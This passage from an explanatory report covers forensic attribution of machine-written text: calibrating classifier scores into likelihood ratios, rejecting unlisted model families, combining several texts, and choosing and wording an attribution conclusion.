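A classifier may give the same label to a text that resembles C slightly more than B and to one that resembles C far more. The classifier's scores give an analyst more of the evidence, but raw scores often overstate how strong it is. For example, if the natural logarithm of the ratio of C's score to B's is 4, the scores favour C by about 55 to 1, but C may be the source much less often than those odds imply.

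Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain calibration by comparison with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To calibrate a text classifier, analysts usually apply logistic regression to scores from texts of known origin. It finds two numbers, α and β, that turn a score into a likelihood ratio:

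log of the likelihood ratio = α + β × score

If α is 0 and β is 0.3, a score of 4 becomes 1.2, which is a ratio of 3.3 to 1 instead of 55 to 1.

The analyst then checks the ratios on further texts of known origin. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For families B and C it would be:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ LR) over C's texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over B's texts]

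LR is the ratio in favour of C. A strong ratio in favour of the wrong family raises the Cllr a lot. A method that always reported a ratio of 1, which favours neither family, would have a Cllr of 1. With ratios based only on the labels in the invented matrix, the Cllr for B and C is 0.70. If the analyst reported 100 instead of 2.8 for every text labelled "C", the Cllr would rise to 1.25, which is worse than reporting no evidence.

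In *Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features*, Ishihara (2017) found a Cllr of 0.68 and an accuracy of about 76% with 500-word samples of people's chat messages. With 2,500 words, the Cllr fell to 0.22 and the accuracy rose to about 94%.

Calibration texts should resemble the disputed text, but similar texts can be hard to find. Barlow and colleagues point out that they may be rare when the disputed text is a threat, for example. For language models, the version also matters. On familiar versions, Ko and colleagues' ATLAS made so few errors that the label "Claude" must have been at least 70 times as likely for a Claude text as for a Gemini text. On later versions, it mislabelled so many Gemini texts as Claude's that the label was only about 3 times as likely for a Claude text. An analyst who calibrated on the old versions would therefore greatly overstate the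 strength of the evidence about a text from a new one.

Forensic researchers have begun to apply calibrated likelihood ratios to machine-written text. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o imitate people's emails, text messages and tweets, then measured whether the evidence pointed to the imitated person as the writer. A positive log-likelihood ratio supports that person as the writer, a negative one counts against them, and one near zero is inconclusive. The imitations generally failed to pass as the person's own writing. But evidence against a particular person isn't evidence that GPT-4o wrote the text, which would require a separate comparison with other models.

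*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) comes closer to that question. It tests whether one named model wrote a text or some other source did, human or machine. The method is a hypothesis test and doesn't produce a likelihood ratio. Users can set a stricter rule when a positive result could lead to disciplinary action than when it only flags a text for human review.

### When the true source is not on the list

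A closed-set classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the listed sources, even if none of them wrote the text. If an unlisted family D writes a little like a listed family C and nothing like the others, the classifier may assign 95% of its confidence to C for D's texts. For instance, ATLAS assigned most of Grok-4.7's texts to GPT when its only choices were GPT, Claude and Gemini.

One remedy is a rejection threshold, where the classifier names a source only if its confidence is high enough and otherwise returns "unknown". *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) sets the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of images from known generators. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown sources, but also more texts or images that the classifier could have attributed correctly.

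To test a threshold, researchers leave a source out of training and see whether the classifier rejects its texts. *Who Wrote the Book?* did this with each of ten models in turn. The researchers chose the threshold on a separate set of books and applied it to every test book, because in a real case nobody knows whether the source is on the list. The table shows results for classifiers with plenty of training data. AUROC, which comes from a separate test, is the probability that a random book by a known model gets a higher confidence score than a random book by a left-out model.

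| Method | F1, known models | F1, left-out models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| BERT-AA | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| TRACE (one entropy-based version) | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The n-gram classifier usually assigned lower confidence to books by unknown models (AUROC 0.90), but it was poor at rejecting them, probably because its threshold was in the wrong place. Its score for left-out models also varied widely between the three random splits of the data, so a threshold that works in one test may fail in another.

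More training data doesn't always help. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, ran similar tests on books in six languages. A classifier based on the network XLM-RoBERTa got worse at handling unknown models in Italian, Chinese and English when it was trained on more books. They suggest the classifier may have become overconfident.

Unknown models with a relative on the list seem especially hard to reject. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, the six models with a relative among the other nine scored 0.29 on average when left out, compared with 0.45 for the four without one. In the image study, the hardest generators to reject were fine-tuned versions of a family that was still on the list.

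For family attribution, though, a classifier that names a relative of the true model is still right. A researcher should therefore leave whole families out of the training data and record which names the classifier gives to their texts. Suppose that, with a threshold in place, it labels 80 of 100 texts from C as "C", but also 40 of 100 from a left-out family. A text from C is then only twice as likely to get that label as a text from the left-out family. Another unknown family could be even closer to C, so this test can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out.

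### Combining several texts

Several texts from one source can be much stronger evidence than a single text. If the classifier's errors are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios. Three texts labelled "C" favour C over B by about 23 to 1, and five by about 184 to 1. Even if B is ten times as common, five "C" labels give C a 95% chance of being the source. A "B" label has a ratio of 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.1, so if one of the five labels were "B", the combined ratio would fall from 184 to about 6.

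The errors often aren't independent. Suppose B's test texts came equally from three versions, and the 31 that the classifier labelled "C" all came from the newest. Someone who always used that version would have nearly every text labelled "C". If the writer is equally likely to have used each version, five "C" labels favour C by only about 2 to 1, not the 184 to 1 calculated by treating the errors as independent. It is safer to group the test texts into sets of five, with every set drawn from a single version, and calibrate on whole sets.

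The analyst also needs a reason other than the labels to think the texts share a source. A student may have written one essay alone and used a chatbot for another. Choosing only the essays that the classifier labelled "C" would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Investigators who can question a model directly can choose what to ask and gather evidence much faster than those who have only finished essays. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified the correct model out of 94 from forty one-word answers 92.5% of the time. Accuracy was 81% with ten selected questions, each asked twice, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones.

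Running several classifiers on one text can help too, but multiplying their ratios would count shared evidence more than once. The Japanese study avoids this by using logistic regression to combine and calibrate the scores of several systems in a single step.

### Choosing what to report

When a text is labelled "C", an analyst can name family C, name B and C as a group, say only that a machine wrote the text, or decline to answer. The table shows how often each of the first three answers would be right under the invented matrix. The last column assumes a classroom where people wrote 95% of the texts and A, B and C wrote equal shares of the rest.

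| Conclusion | Four sources equally common | People wrote 95% of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Family C | 70% | 30% |
| B or C | 95% | 41% |
| A machine | 98% | 42% |

Naming the group removes most of the risk of confusing the two families, but even the broadest conclusion is usually wrong in the classroom. The 42% is uncertain because it depends on only three human texts that the classifier labelled "C". Chance variation in that count alone gives a range of about 20% to 68%. *Who Wrote This?* gives a similar example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of AI essays and 95% of human ones. An essay it flags has a 16% chance of being AI-written if 1% of all essays are, and a 95% chance if half are.

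**Naming a family** requires a high ratio against every plausible rival, including left-out families, measured on texts of the same kind and length from current versions. A wrong name could lead an employer to discipline someone for using a banned service when they had used an approved one. Naming a version requires even more evidence. In Modarres and colleagues' tests on pairs of Llama models, a label favoured one model over the other by a ratio of only about 1.6 to 2.6.

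**Naming a group** is the better choice when the evidence points strongly away from every source outside the group but only weakly distinguishes its members, as with B and C. Researchers should choose the groups in advance, as they should when merging labels. An error can still put an innocent person under suspicion, and a reader may treat "B or C" as proof that the text came from whichever service that person used.

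**Saying only "machine"** makes sense when the evidence against a human writer is strong but the family is unclear. This answer requires a low false-positive rate on texts by comparable people, such as students writing the same kind of essay. An error does the most harm here, because someone who wrote every word could be accused of cheating. The analyst must also say whether "machine" includes edited human text.

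Even a correct attribution may not show that anyone broke a rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares two reviewers of a scientific paper. One writes a review and has a model correct the English, which most conferences and journals allow. The other breaks the rules by pasting the confidential paper into a chatbot, but writes the review alone. A detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer's text.

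Declining to name a source is right when the text is too short, comes from an untested genre or falls below the rejection threshold. Janga and Zhan decide in advance which lengths are too short, without using the text's score. Their system returns "insufficient evidence at this length" if a detector is unlikely to catch a required share of machine texts of that length. When they required 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. They estimate that the simplest detector would need about 1,100 tokens. They also recommend against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

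Declining to name a source can let someone who broke the rules go undetected. It can also leave an innocent person under suspicion, particularly if others read "insufficient evidence" as a veiled accusation. The report should state that the test supports neither side.

The analyst should explain what each number means. According to *Who Wrote This?*, "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, a rescaled score or the estimated share of AI-like sentences. For the invented text, an analyst could write: "This result is about 2.8 times as likely for a text by C as for one by B (95% interval 2.1 to 3.8). We measured this on 100 texts per family, of the same kind and length as the disputed text. We did not test families other than A, B and C." Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a score alone gives an accused person nothing to dispute. With this wording, the person could point out that the analyst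 had tested an older version of B, or produce drafts and notes that change the prior odds.
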